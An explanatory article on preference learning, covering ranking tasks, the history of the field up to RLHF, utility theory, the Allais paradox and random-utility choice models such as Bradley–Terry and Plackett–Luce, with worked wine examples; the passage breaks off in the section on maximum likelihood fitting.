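# Preference learning: label ranking, instance ranking, utility theory and preference elicitation

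## What preference learning is

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that predicts orderings from examples in which one thing ranks above another. The examples may be explicit, such as star ratings, or implicit, such as the search results a user clicks and those the same user skips. A program uses these examples to build a rule for ordering new things, or the same things in new circumstances. Search engines use such rules to order web pages, and online shops use them to order the products they recommend.

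Preference learning takes its terms for preferences from economics and philosophy, and its terms for learning from statistics and computer science. The word "preference" changed meaning when the field adopted it.

### Preferences, rankings and utility

An *alternative* is one of the things that someone compares or ranks. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) uses four wines as an example: a Biferno Rosso, a Malbec, a Chardonnay and a Sauvignon Blanc. If a drinker tries the Malbec and the Chardonnay and prefers the Malbec, that observation is a *pairwise comparison*.

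A *preference relation* is the set of all statements "A is at least as good as B" that hold for one chooser. The drinker strictly prefers the Malbec to the Chardonnay if the Malbec is at least as good as the Chardonnay but the Chardonnay is not at least as good as the Malbec. If each is at least as good as the other, the drinker is indifferent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most applications also assume that the relation is complete, meaning that it covers every pair, and many treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. People do not always satisfy either condition.

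A *ranking* orders all the alternatives from best to worst without ties. Four wines have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings, and ten wines have more than 3.6 million. One pairwise comparison among the four wines rules out half of the 24.

A *utility function* gives each alternative a number, higher for what the chooser prefers, so sorting by the number recovers the preference order. Many sets of numbers give the same order, as 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 3, 2, 1 do. Economists have worked out which preference relations have a utility function and how much its numbers mean.

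### Learning from examples

A machine learning program starts from *training data*, a collection of past cases with known outcomes. Each case is an *instance*, usually described by a list of *features*, such as the acidity, density and sulphate content of a wine. In ordinary classification, every training instance has a *label*, one of a fixed, finite set of names or grades, and the program searches a family of functions for one that predicts the label from the features.

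To choose among the functions it needs a *loss function*, which puts a number on how far a prediction lies from the true outcome. For rankings, one simple loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order. If a prediction swaps the top two of four wines, the loss is 1; if it turns the whole list upside down, the loss is 6. With N training cases, true outcomes yᵢ and predictions h(xᵢ), the average loss is

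(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)).

The goal is *generalisation*, a low loss on cases that the program has not seen. A low average loss on the training data is weak evidence of this, because a sufficiently flexible function can memorise the data, including noise and errors.

Preference learning differs from this pattern in two respects, which Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010) set out in *Preference Learning*, the first book devoted to the field. Its output is a structure such as a ranking, whereas classification produces a single value. Its training examples also seldom contain a complete output. A diner who picks the Malbec out of the four wines has shown, at most, that they prefer it to the other three, which leaves six of the 24 rankings possible.

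### Three ranking tasks

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier divide ranking problems into three tasks, each named after the thing that the program puts in order.

*Label ranking* is the task of ordering a fixed set of labels for each new instance. For example, a restaurant that stocks four wines may want to rank them for each meal. The meal is the instance, with features such as the main ingredient and the time of day. The wines are the labels, and the program has only their names, not their acidity or colour. The training data consist of past meals, each with one or more comparisons, such as "with this dish, the Malbec over the Chardonnay". For a new meal, the program returns one of the 24 possible rankings. It cannot place a fifth wine. Ordinary classification is a special case, since a single correct label is equivalent to a set of comparisons in which that label is preferred to every other. Other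 examples are a travel company ordering its types of holiday apartment for a customer of a given age and income, and a data scientist choosing which learning algorithms to try first on a new dataset.

In *instance ranking*, a program learns from graded instances how to put new ones in order. For example, a wine merchant may have records of the features of several hundred wines, with a grade from one to five for each, and want to order a new shipment by quality. The wines are the instances, and the grades are their ordered labels. The program has to place wines that deserve higher grades above wines that deserve lower ones, but it need not grade the new wines, and the order within a grade does not matter. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier give the example of a reviewer who must order submitted papers after seeing others marked reject, weak reject, weak accept and accept.

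In *object ranking*, the merchant has no grades, only the results of tastings in which somebody tried two wines and preferred one. Each wine again has features, so the learned rule extends to bottles that nobody has compared. The standard application is in search engines. If a user skips the first two results and clicks the third, the engine's operator can record that the user preferred the third page to the first two. Unlike label ranking, the basic form of the task ignores circumstances, so the wines have a single order regardless of the meal.

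| Task | What stays the same | What changes | Training data | Wine example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label ranking | The set of labels | The instance, described by features | Instances, each with comparisons between labels | Order four known wines for a new meal |
| Instance ranking | The scale of grades | The set of instances to order | Instances, each with a grade | Order new wines after seeing wines graded one to five |
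| Object ranking | The circumstances of the choice | The set of objects to order | Comparisons between objects | Order new wines after seeing which of two a taster preferred |

Some of these tasks are more distinct than others. Instance ranking and object ranking both produce a rule for ordering new things, but they differ in the training data and in the standard the result has to meet. Hüllermeier and Słowiński treat instance ranking as a close variant of object ranking, and Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* (2010) names only object ranking and label ranking. Grades can also be converted into comparisons (a wine with five stars ranks above a wine with three), but the grades can't be recovered from the comparisons. Converting them can be useful when several people did the grading, because a seven from one person may not mean the same as a seven from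 another. Some methods combine the tasks, using features of both the wine and the meal to order new wines for new meals.

In operations research, "ranking" means arranging things in a total order, as it does here, but assigning things to ordered grades is called "sorting".

### Scores or comparisons

Two techniques apply to all three tasks. A program can learn a score for each alternative, or it can learn a predicate, a yes-or-no test that predicts whether one alternative ranks above another.

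The scoring function has the form of a utility function. In object and instance ranking, a single function f turns a wine's features into a number, and the program sorts the wines by that number. In label ranking, each label needs its own function of the instance. If the Malbec's function gives 2.1 for a steak dinner and the Chardonnay's gives 0.4, the Malbec ranks higher for that dinner. When the training data are grades, fitting f resembles ordinary regression. When they are comparisons, a method can learn f without any scores in the training data. Each comparison becomes a constraint, such as "f should be larger for this wine than for that one", and the program looks for the f that satisfies as many constraints as possible.

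The predicate uses comparisons more directly, since each one is already an example of what the predicate must output. One common design for label ranking trains a separate model for every pair of labels, so four wines require six models and m labels require m(m − 1)/2. Training does not guarantee that the predictions are consistent. The predicate may place the Malbec above the Biferno, the Biferno above the Chardonnay and the Chardonnay above the Malbec, in which case every possible ranking contradicts at least one prediction. A further step has to turn the predictions into a ranking, for instance by adding up each wine's predicted wins.

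Scores always give a ranking because numbers can always be put in order, but fitting them assumes that the preferences are complete and transitive. A pairwise preference predicate can also represent cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This is an advantage if the researcher wants to study cycles. If the application needs a ranking, the last step removes them anyway, and the predicate's main remaining advantage is simpler training.

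A stronger assumption, if true, can make learning much easier. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier consider items described by four yes-or-no attributes. There are 16 such items and about 20 trillion ways to rank them. If the chooser decides by the most important attribute and consults the next only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words, only 384 rankings remain. They add that real preferences rarely have this form. For example, a diner may want red wine with meat and white with fish.

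### Two meanings of "preference"

In machine learning, "preference" covers any order relation. In Hüllermeier and Słowiński's examples, "A is preferred to B" may mean that algorithm A outperforms algorithm B on some problem, or that student A finished a degree sooner than student B. Philosophers and economists usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it concerns value rather than fact, belongs to a person or group, and compares one item with another. The philosopher Daniel Hausman narrows the notion further, holding that preferences in economics are *total* evaluations, judgments that one thing is better than another all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects that account and argues that economics does not need the kind of explicit definition Hausman seeks.

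The same code can learn from running times and from wine tastings, but the learned score represents something very different in each case. Running times can be measured, so a score fitted to them estimates an algorithm's speed rather than a person's utility. There is no comparable way to measure which wine a taster prefers. Practitioners of multiple criteria decision aiding, a field of operations research that helps people make complicated choices, even assume that a person's preferences do not exist beforehand but take shape during the consultation.

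A preference relation describes one chooser's preferences, but training data often pool many people's, and preference learning usually aims at accuracy averaged over a population. If half the tasters prefer the Malbec to the Chardonnay and half the reverse, a single scoring function fitted to the pooled data will give the two wines about the same score, even though every taster prefers one to the other.

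### A short history

An early and influential method came from backgammon. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wanted a neural network to imitate an expert's choice of move. An earlier network had learned from numerical scores for individual moves, but experts do not naturally think in scores, and scoring every legal move, including the hopeless ones, takes a long time. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1989), he therefore recorded only the expert's chosen move and trained the network on pairs of resulting positions, with the one produced by that move marked as better. To prevent contradictions, he built the network from two mirror-image halves. Each half reduced one position to a single number, and the output depended on the two numbers. After training, one half alone served as a scoring function.

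In the largest and hardest category of positions, agreement with the expert rose from 58% to 65%, and the network used about 300 adjustable weights, compared with 8,000 in its predecessor. Agreement fell from 56% to 54% in one of the four smaller categories. The new network also encoded the board differently, so training on comparisons may not account for all of the improvement. Learning a score from comparisons, as Tesauro did, is still the usual approach.

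Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1998) used the predicate in *Learning to Order Things*. Their motivating example was an email program. A user who opens the third message first shows that it should have been listed above the first two, but not that it is urgent. Their method learns a predicate that gives, for any two items, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that one belongs above the other, and then looks for the ranking that agrees best with those values. They proved that this search is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for every case, but they gave a fast procedure whose result always achieves at least half the best possible agreement.

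Cohen and colleagues tested the approach by combining 16 ways of searching the web for the home pages of machine learning researchers. The combined system ranked the right page 4.9 on average, compared with 7.7 for a plain search on the name and 5.3 for the best single strategy. However, they simulated the user feedback and acknowledge that real clicks would be noisier.

For another decade, such work went on under several names, including "learning to rank". A series of workshops starting in 2004 brought some of it together. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier proposed the three-task terminology in their 2010 book because no common terminology existed, and they acknowledged in the preface that the field still had no agreed boundary. In *Preference Learning* (2014), written after a seminar with economists, statisticians and operations researchers, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues still described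 the field as being at an early stage.

The application that made the field widely known grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Designers often find it hard to write down a reward that captures what they want. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently proposed in 2011 to infer the objective from comparisons between behaviours. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a network on such comparisons and used its scores as the reward. Such a network is now called a reward model. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" became the usual term for the method only later, and OpenAI used the method in training ChatGPT. Some authors now use "preference learning" to mean only this work. The subtitle of *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*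 (2026), for example, describes the work as a unification of "preference learning for large language models".

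## What a utility function represents

A method that learns a score for each alternative assumes that a utility function can represent the preferences it models. If the set of alternatives is finite, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. This is the finite case of what economists call the ordinal representation theorem.

### Ordinal utility

Let A ≽ B mean "A is at least as good as B", and let u(A) be the number of alternatives that A is at least as good as, counting A itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A ≽ B does not hold, then B ≽ A by completeness, so everything in A's count is also in B's. B's count also includes B itself, which A's does not, so u(B) > u(A). Therefore u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Conversely, any preferences that have a utility function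 must be complete and transitive, because the relation ≥ on numbers is both.

A drinker might like the Malbec best of four wines and the Sauvignon Blanc least, and be indifferent between the Biferno and the Chardonnay. If each wine's utility is the number of wines it is at least as good as, including itself, the Malbec gets 4, the Biferno and the Chardonnay get 3 each, and the Sauvignon Blanc gets 1.

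If f is any strictly increasing function, f(u) represents the same preferences as u, because f(u(A)) ≥ f(u(B)) exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Cubing the drinker's utilities, for example, gives 64, 27, 27 and 1. The gap between the Malbec and the Biferno grows from 1 to 37, while the gap between the Biferno and the Sauvignon Blanc grows from 2 to 26, so the larger gap becomes the smaller one. Utility is *ordinal* when only the order of the numbers has meaning.

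Hausman argues in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that it is a mistake to say someone picks a banana over an apple because the banana has more utility, since the higher number only records the preference. When economists say that people maximise utility, they mean that people choose an option only if they prefer no other available option to it.

In the nineteenth century, most economists took utility to be an amount of pleasure and thought that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure such amounts accurately, and concluded that social scientists should make only ordinal comparisons. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and argued that economists should give up *cardinal* utility, in which the relative size of differences also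 has meaning.

### Preferences that have no utility function

Complete and transitive preferences over infinitely many alternatives do not always have a utility function. The economist Gerard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. In Hausman's version, Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. Economists call such dictionary-style preferences *lexicographic*. If efficiency and acceleration can each take any value between 0 and 1, no utility function represents Helen's preferences, even though they are complete and transitive.

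To see why, suppose u is one. For each level of efficiency x, Helen prefers the car (x, 1), with the best acceleration, to the car (x, 0), with the worst. So u(x, 0) < u(x, 1), and there is an interval between the two. If y is a higher level of efficiency than x, Helen prefers even (y, 0) to (x, 1), so the interval for y lies entirely above the interval for x. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals do not overlap, each contains a different one. There would then be at least as many fractions as levels of efficiency. But the fractions are countable, meaning they fit into a single numbered list, and the numbers between 0 and 1 are not, so u cannot exist.

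The argument depends on there being uncountably many cars. If Helen's cars fit into a finite or infinite list a₁, a₂, a₃, …, a small change to the counting proof gives her a utility function, where u(A) is the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every car aₙ that A is at least as good as. When the list is finite, there is often a simpler formula. If efficiency is a whole number and acceleration is a whole number from 0 to 99, then 100 × efficiency + acceleration represents her preferences. Similarly, 8a + 4b + 2c + d represents a dictionary order over items with four yes-or-no attributes.

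Debreu's own theorem excludes cases like Helen's by also requiring continuity. For every alternative, the set of alternatives at least as good as it and the set of alternatives no better than it must each include their boundary. Helen's preferences violate this condition. She prefers any car with acceleration 0.2 and efficiency even slightly above 0.5 to a car with efficiency 0.5 and acceleration 0.8, but her preference reverses when both cars have efficiency 0.5. Preferences over a finite set of alternatives always satisfy this condition.

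### Choices under risk

Ordinal utility is enough to predict choices between certain outcomes, but not choices that involve chance. Suppose two drinkers both prefer A, the Malbec, to B, the Biferno, and B to C, the Sauvignon Blanc. The first has utilities (1, 0.6, 0) for A, B and C, and the second has (1, 0.3, 0). They make the same choice between any two bottles. Now a shop offers each of them either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. The expected utility of the toss, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for both. If they choose by expected utility, the first drinker takes B, which has a utility of 0.6 for her, and the second takes the toss, because B has a utility of only 0.3 for him.

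Someone who knew all their preferences between sure outcomes could not have predicted this difference. Predicting choices under risk requires information about preferences between risky options, or an assumption that replaces it.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how preferences between risky options give the numbers a cardinal meaning. They described each option as a *lottery*, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If L and N are lotteries, pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. Only the final probabilities count. For example, a coin toss that gives C on tails and a second toss between A and C on heads is the same lottery as a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C. This convention leaves no room for enjoying the gambling itself. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, has four axioms:

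1. *Completeness*: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
2. *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. *Continuity*: if the chooser prefers L to M and M to N, then for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the chooser is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
4. *Independence*: for any lottery N and any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

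Continuity here is a different condition from Debreu's, and more open to dispute. Hausman imagines Arlo, who prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to a slow death by torture. Continuity implies that if the chance of torture is small enough, Arlo would take a gamble that otherwise pays $100 over a certain $10. Hausman asks whether it would be irrational to refuse. A common reply is that people run tiny risks of death for small gains, for instance when they drive across town to save ten dollars.

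Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which is better. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers a game with a 10% chance of winning a pitcher of beer to one with a 20% chance of winning a pint. That preference should stay the same if it becomes less likely that there will be a game.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M if and only if the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The expected utility of a lottery that gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ is Σᵢ pᵢu(xᵢ).

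When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof shows how to build u. Give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is as good as some lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, and that p becomes the outcome's utility. (Analysts use the same comparison, called the standard gamble, to elicit people's preferences.) By independence, one can replace each prize in a lottery with the equivalent chance of the best outcome. For the first drinker, whose utility for B is 0.6, a lottery with a 30% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and a 20% chance of C becomes a 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 chance of A and otherwise C, so it is as good as B for certain. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and a larger chance is better.

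The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale is arbitrary. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, turns every expected utility E into aE + b, so the order of the lotteries stays the same. No other kind of change to u is possible if its expected value must still represent the preferences. Suppose v also represents them this way, and B is as good as a lottery that gives A with probability 0.6 and C otherwise. Then v(B) must equal 0.6v(A) + 0.4v(C). The values of v at the two ends of the scale therefore determine all its other values.

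Temperature scales have the same structure. One rise in temperature can be twice another, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention. The first drinker's utilities could equally be 30, 26 and 20, since the step from B to A would still be two thirds of the step from C to B. But squaring is no longer harmless, because it turns (1, 0.6, 0) into (1, 0.36, 0), and a drinker with those utilities would take the coin toss.

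### Subjective probability

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given, but few real choices come with agreed probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences. (Frank Ramsey had sketched a theory of this kind in 1926.) In Savage's theory, people have preferences between *acts*, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If someone would rather win a bottle of Malbec if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads, they consider rain more than 50% likely. Enough preferences of this kind, if they satisfy Savage's consistency axioms, determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is again unique except for its scale and zero point.

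A drawback of Savage's theory is that it requires a very large set of acts. For every outcome, there must be an act that produces it in every state of the world. As Thoma points out, this includes an act that makes someone very happy even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow, and completeness requires people to have preferences about all such acts.

Savage uses the *sure-thing principle* in place of independence. If one act is at least as good as another both if an event happens and if it does not, then it is at least as good overall. Daniel Ellsberg raised a well-known problem for this principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think the probability of black is below one third. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests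 that they think it is above one third, so no single probability for black fits both choices.

### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. It consists of two choices between gambles whose payoffs depend on drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
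| First choice: option 2 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice: option 3 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: option 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take option 1, the certain $1 million, in the first choice and option 4 in the second. No utility function fits both decisions. Set the utility of $0 to zero, and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Preferring option 1 to option 2 requires u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. Preferring option 4 to option 3 requires 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

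In the table, the two options within each choice pay the same on tickets 1 to 89. On the other eleven tickets, option 1 pays the same as option 3, and option 2 pays the same as option 4. Under independence, tickets on which both options pay the same should not affect the decision, so the two choices are equivalent.

How often people choose in this way depends heavily on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, like the millions in Allais's example, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present each lottery as a plain list of probabilities.

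A related pattern, the *common ratio effect*, has led to a more recent dispute. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected utility maximiser must still prefer the $3,000 option, because dividing both sides of an inequality by four does not reverse it. Many people, however, switch to the $4,000 option.

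Experimenters usually test for the effect by checking whether the safer option is less popular in the second pair. In 2024 McGranaghan and colleagues argued that this test is biased. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If people make random errors of a constant size, they will make more mistakes in the second pair, and their choices will be closer to an even split. The share choosing the safer option could fall from 70% to 55% even if everyone's underlying preferences satisfied independence. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic effect when they asked people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them.

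Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation method has biases of its own, and that the bias in the usual test depends on where the randomness comes from. If people's tastes fluctuate but they maximise expected utility at every moment, the two percentages should be equal. They recommend a stricter test, which requires a majority for the safer option in the first pair and a majority for the riskier option in the second. Errors that only pull choices towards an even split cannot produce that result. Of 143 earlier studies, 41% pass the stricter test and 7% show the reverse pattern. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid link this difference to the choice of payoffs and probabilities, since earlier researchers had mostly tested a narrow range. Noise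 alone therefore does not explain the violations, which seem to be concentrated in a certain kind of problem.

The usual explanation is that people are attracted to certainty, but the certain option in Allais's first choice is also the only one that cannot leave the chooser with nothing. Stecher and colleagues (2020) ran laboratory experiments to test whether people are instead averse to receiving nothing. They found support for this aversion, and little or no evidence that certainty itself mattered.

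This does not settle whether the Allais choices are irrational. Savage thought they were. He argued that a reason for preferring one option to another has to come from the cases in which their outcomes differ, and on tickets 1 to 89 the outcomes are the same. On his view, a person who notices this should revise one of the two choices. But the choices are common, and many people find them reasonable on reflection. Even if they are mistakes, a researcher who infers people's utilities by assuming they maximise expected utility will sometimes infer wrongly.

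Another possibility is that "$0" does not describe the outcome fully. Drawing ticket 100 after turning down a certain million may be much worse than drawing it when the chance of winning was poor anyway. If those are two different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. This works well for an example Thoma takes from the economist Mark Machina, in which someone has a 99% chance of a trip to Venice. If they miss out, they would rather be bored at home than watch a film about Venice, although they would normally prefer the film. Watching the film while disappointed is plainly a different outcome from watching it without disappointment. The Allais case is less clear, and Thoma cites Michael Weber's argument that disappointment and regret cannot remove the contradiction there.

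More generally, if any difference in circumstances makes a new outcome, one can remove every apparent violation of the axioms by redescribing the outcomes, and the axioms then exclude nothing. The philosopher John Broome proposes to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This lets the axioms exclude some preferences again, but it requires a view about which preferences are rational, and the axioms were supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

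The remaining response is to weaken independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about features of a lottery as a whole, such as how certain it is. A simple rule of this kind starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Weighting by the chance itself would give ordinary expected utility. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, option 1 scores 1 and option 2 scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. Option 3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121, and option 4 scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. The rule therefore favours option 1 over option 2 and option 4 over option 3, as many people do. Predicting someone's choices under a rule like this requires knowing their attitude to risk as well as their utilities.

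### What the numbers measure

The idea of averaging utilities is much older than the axioms. In the eighteenth century, mathematicians discussed a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people average the utility of the money, and that an extra dollar adds less utility the more money a person has. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, the game has an expected utility of 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, which is the utility of $4.

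Bernoulli treated utility as something that exists before a choice and helps to explain it. Thoma calls this kind of view *realist*. Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham identified utility with pleasure. That fits badly with a theory of rational choice, because it would make giving up any of one's own pleasure for someone else's irrational. Modern realists usually take utility to be the strength of a person's desires, which may include desires for other people's happiness.

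On the *constructivist* view, utility is only a convenient summary of preferences that satisfy the axioms. Savage presented his theory this way. A realist would say that someone who makes the Allais choices has utilities and may have failed to maximise expected utility, while a constructivist would say that this person has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function at all. A realist can also advise people to work out how strongly they want each outcome and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. A constructivist can only advise them to have preferences that satisfy the axioms, because on this view there is nothing to work out beyond the preferences themselves.

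Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the representation theorems do not support realism, even though they derive a utility function from a person's preferences. Representing a cash machine as a human bank teller who never gets tired does not make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, unchanged. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old utilities, although these no longer describe what he wants.

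Meacham and Weisberg reject the objection that such a case is impossible because desires and preferences cannot differ so completely. They answer that this is an extra assumption about psychology, which does not follow from the theorem, and that the evidence is against a very tight connection between the two. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

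Cardinal utilities are fixed, except for scale and zero point, only among functions that represent preferences by their *expected value*. Let v be e raised to the power u, and rank lotteries by the probability-weighted geometric mean of v. The order of the lotteries stays the same, because the logarithm of that mean is the expected value of u. For the first drinker, u is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, so the step from B to A is smaller than the step from C to B. The corresponding values of v are about 2.72, 1.82 and 1, so the step from B to A is larger. The drinker's choices cannot show which function measures the strength of their desires.

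A realist therefore needs a separate reason to think that people should maximize expected utility. Thoma describes one from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. He argues that if utility covers everything a person cares about, they should judge an option by their best estimate of its utility, and the best estimate of an unknown quantity is its expected value. Buchak's risk-averse chooser can accept that estimate and still object that two gambles with the same expected utility may differ in how bad their worst outcomes are.

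## From noisy choices to a utility scale

The representation theorems assume that a person who faces the same choice twice decides the same way both times. In experiments, people often don't. According to *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), an introduction to models of random choice, a substantial fraction of choices reverse whether the trials are days or minutes apart. For example, a drinker might take the Malbec over the Biferno on three evenings out of four. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, use such frequencies as data. One could instead treat the fourth evening as a mistake or conclude that the drinker is indifferent, but they warn that on the second reading people would probably turn out to be indifferent almost everywhere.

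### Random utility

Psychologists, econometricians and machine learning researchers share a simple model of such choices, called *random utility*. Each alternative has a fixed utility u and a random disturbance ε, which takes a new value at every choice. The person chooses the alternative with the higher u + ε. The disturbance can represent a passing mood, a misjudgment, or any other influence the researcher has not recorded.

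A person chooses A over B when u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B), which is the same as ε(B) − ε(A) < u(A) − u(B). Therefore

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

where F(d) is the probability that the difference between the disturbances is less than d. To get a usable model, one has to choose a shape for F.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed normally distributed disturbances in 1927. If they are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the difference between any two is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2. The probability that A wins is then Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. We can choose the unit of utility so that σ√2 = 1. Then, if A beats B 75% of the time, their utilities differ by about 0.67.

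The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the logistic curve instead:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

In this model the odds that A beats B are e raised to the difference in utility. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, so the utilities differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the differences add up to 2.20 and the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts about 91%. The gap between the two predictions would reach twice the standard error only after nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C.

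The two curves differ more at the extremes. If one alternative beats another 99% of the time, the estimated difference in utility is 4.2 times as large as for a 75% winner under Bradley–Terry, but only 3.4 times as large under Thurstone. The estimated advantage of a near-certain winner therefore depends heavily on which curve the researcher assumed.

### Larger sets and whole rankings

If w(A) = e^u(A), the Bradley–Terry formula becomes w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), so each alternative wins in proportion to its weight. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same rule for sets of any size from one assumption, now called *Luce's choice axiom*. It holds that the ratio between the chances of choosing A and choosing B does not depend on what else is available. Suppose every alternative has some chance of winning, and let w(A) be the chance that the person chooses A from the full list. In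 any shorter list S the ratios stay the same and the chances must still add up to 1, so

P(A from S) = w(A) / (the sum of the weights in S).

Random utility leads to Luce's formula if the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which ε is at most g with probability exp(−e^−g). *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives a short proof. If ε is Gumbel, then e^−ε has an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. Multiplying by e^−u gives the waiting time for an event with rate w = e^u. The alternative with the highest u + ε has the shortest waiting time. Each alternative is therefore chosen with a probability equal to its share of the total rate, as in Luce's formula.

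The economist Daniel McFadden turned this into a method for studying real decisions, such as how people travel to work. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on the work of Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. In McFadden's *multinomial logit*, a formula gives each alternative's utility from its attributes. Suppose the utility of a trip is −0.1 for each dollar it costs and −0.05 for each minute it takes. An $8, 20-minute car trip has utility −1.8, and a $2, 40-minute bus trip has utility −2.2. The model predicts that about 60% of commuters drive. It also implies that saving a minute is worth 50 cents, because 0.05 is half of 0.1. Doubling the noise would halve both estimated coefficients but leave this ratio unchanged. McFadden attributed the randomness mainly to differences in taste between people rather than to one person's changes of mind.

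The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Luce's formula to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best alternative, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the order A, B, C has probability

3/6 × 2/3 × 1/1 = 1/3.

The reverse order has probability 1/6 × 2/5 × 1/1 = 1/15. The probabilities of the three orders that put A above B add up to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5, which is the Bradley–Terry probability for weights of 3 and 2. The two models agree because the order in which all the alarm clocks ring is a Plackett–Luce ranking, and whether A's clock rings before B's does not depend on C's.

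### Fitting the utilities

Suppose a taster compares each pair of three wines 20 times. A beats B 15 times, B beats C 15 times, and A beats C 16 times. No Bradley–Terry utilities fit these results exactly, because 75% in each of the first two pairs would imply 18 wins for A over C. The usual solution is *maximum likelihood*, which selects the utilities that make the observed results most probable. It maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

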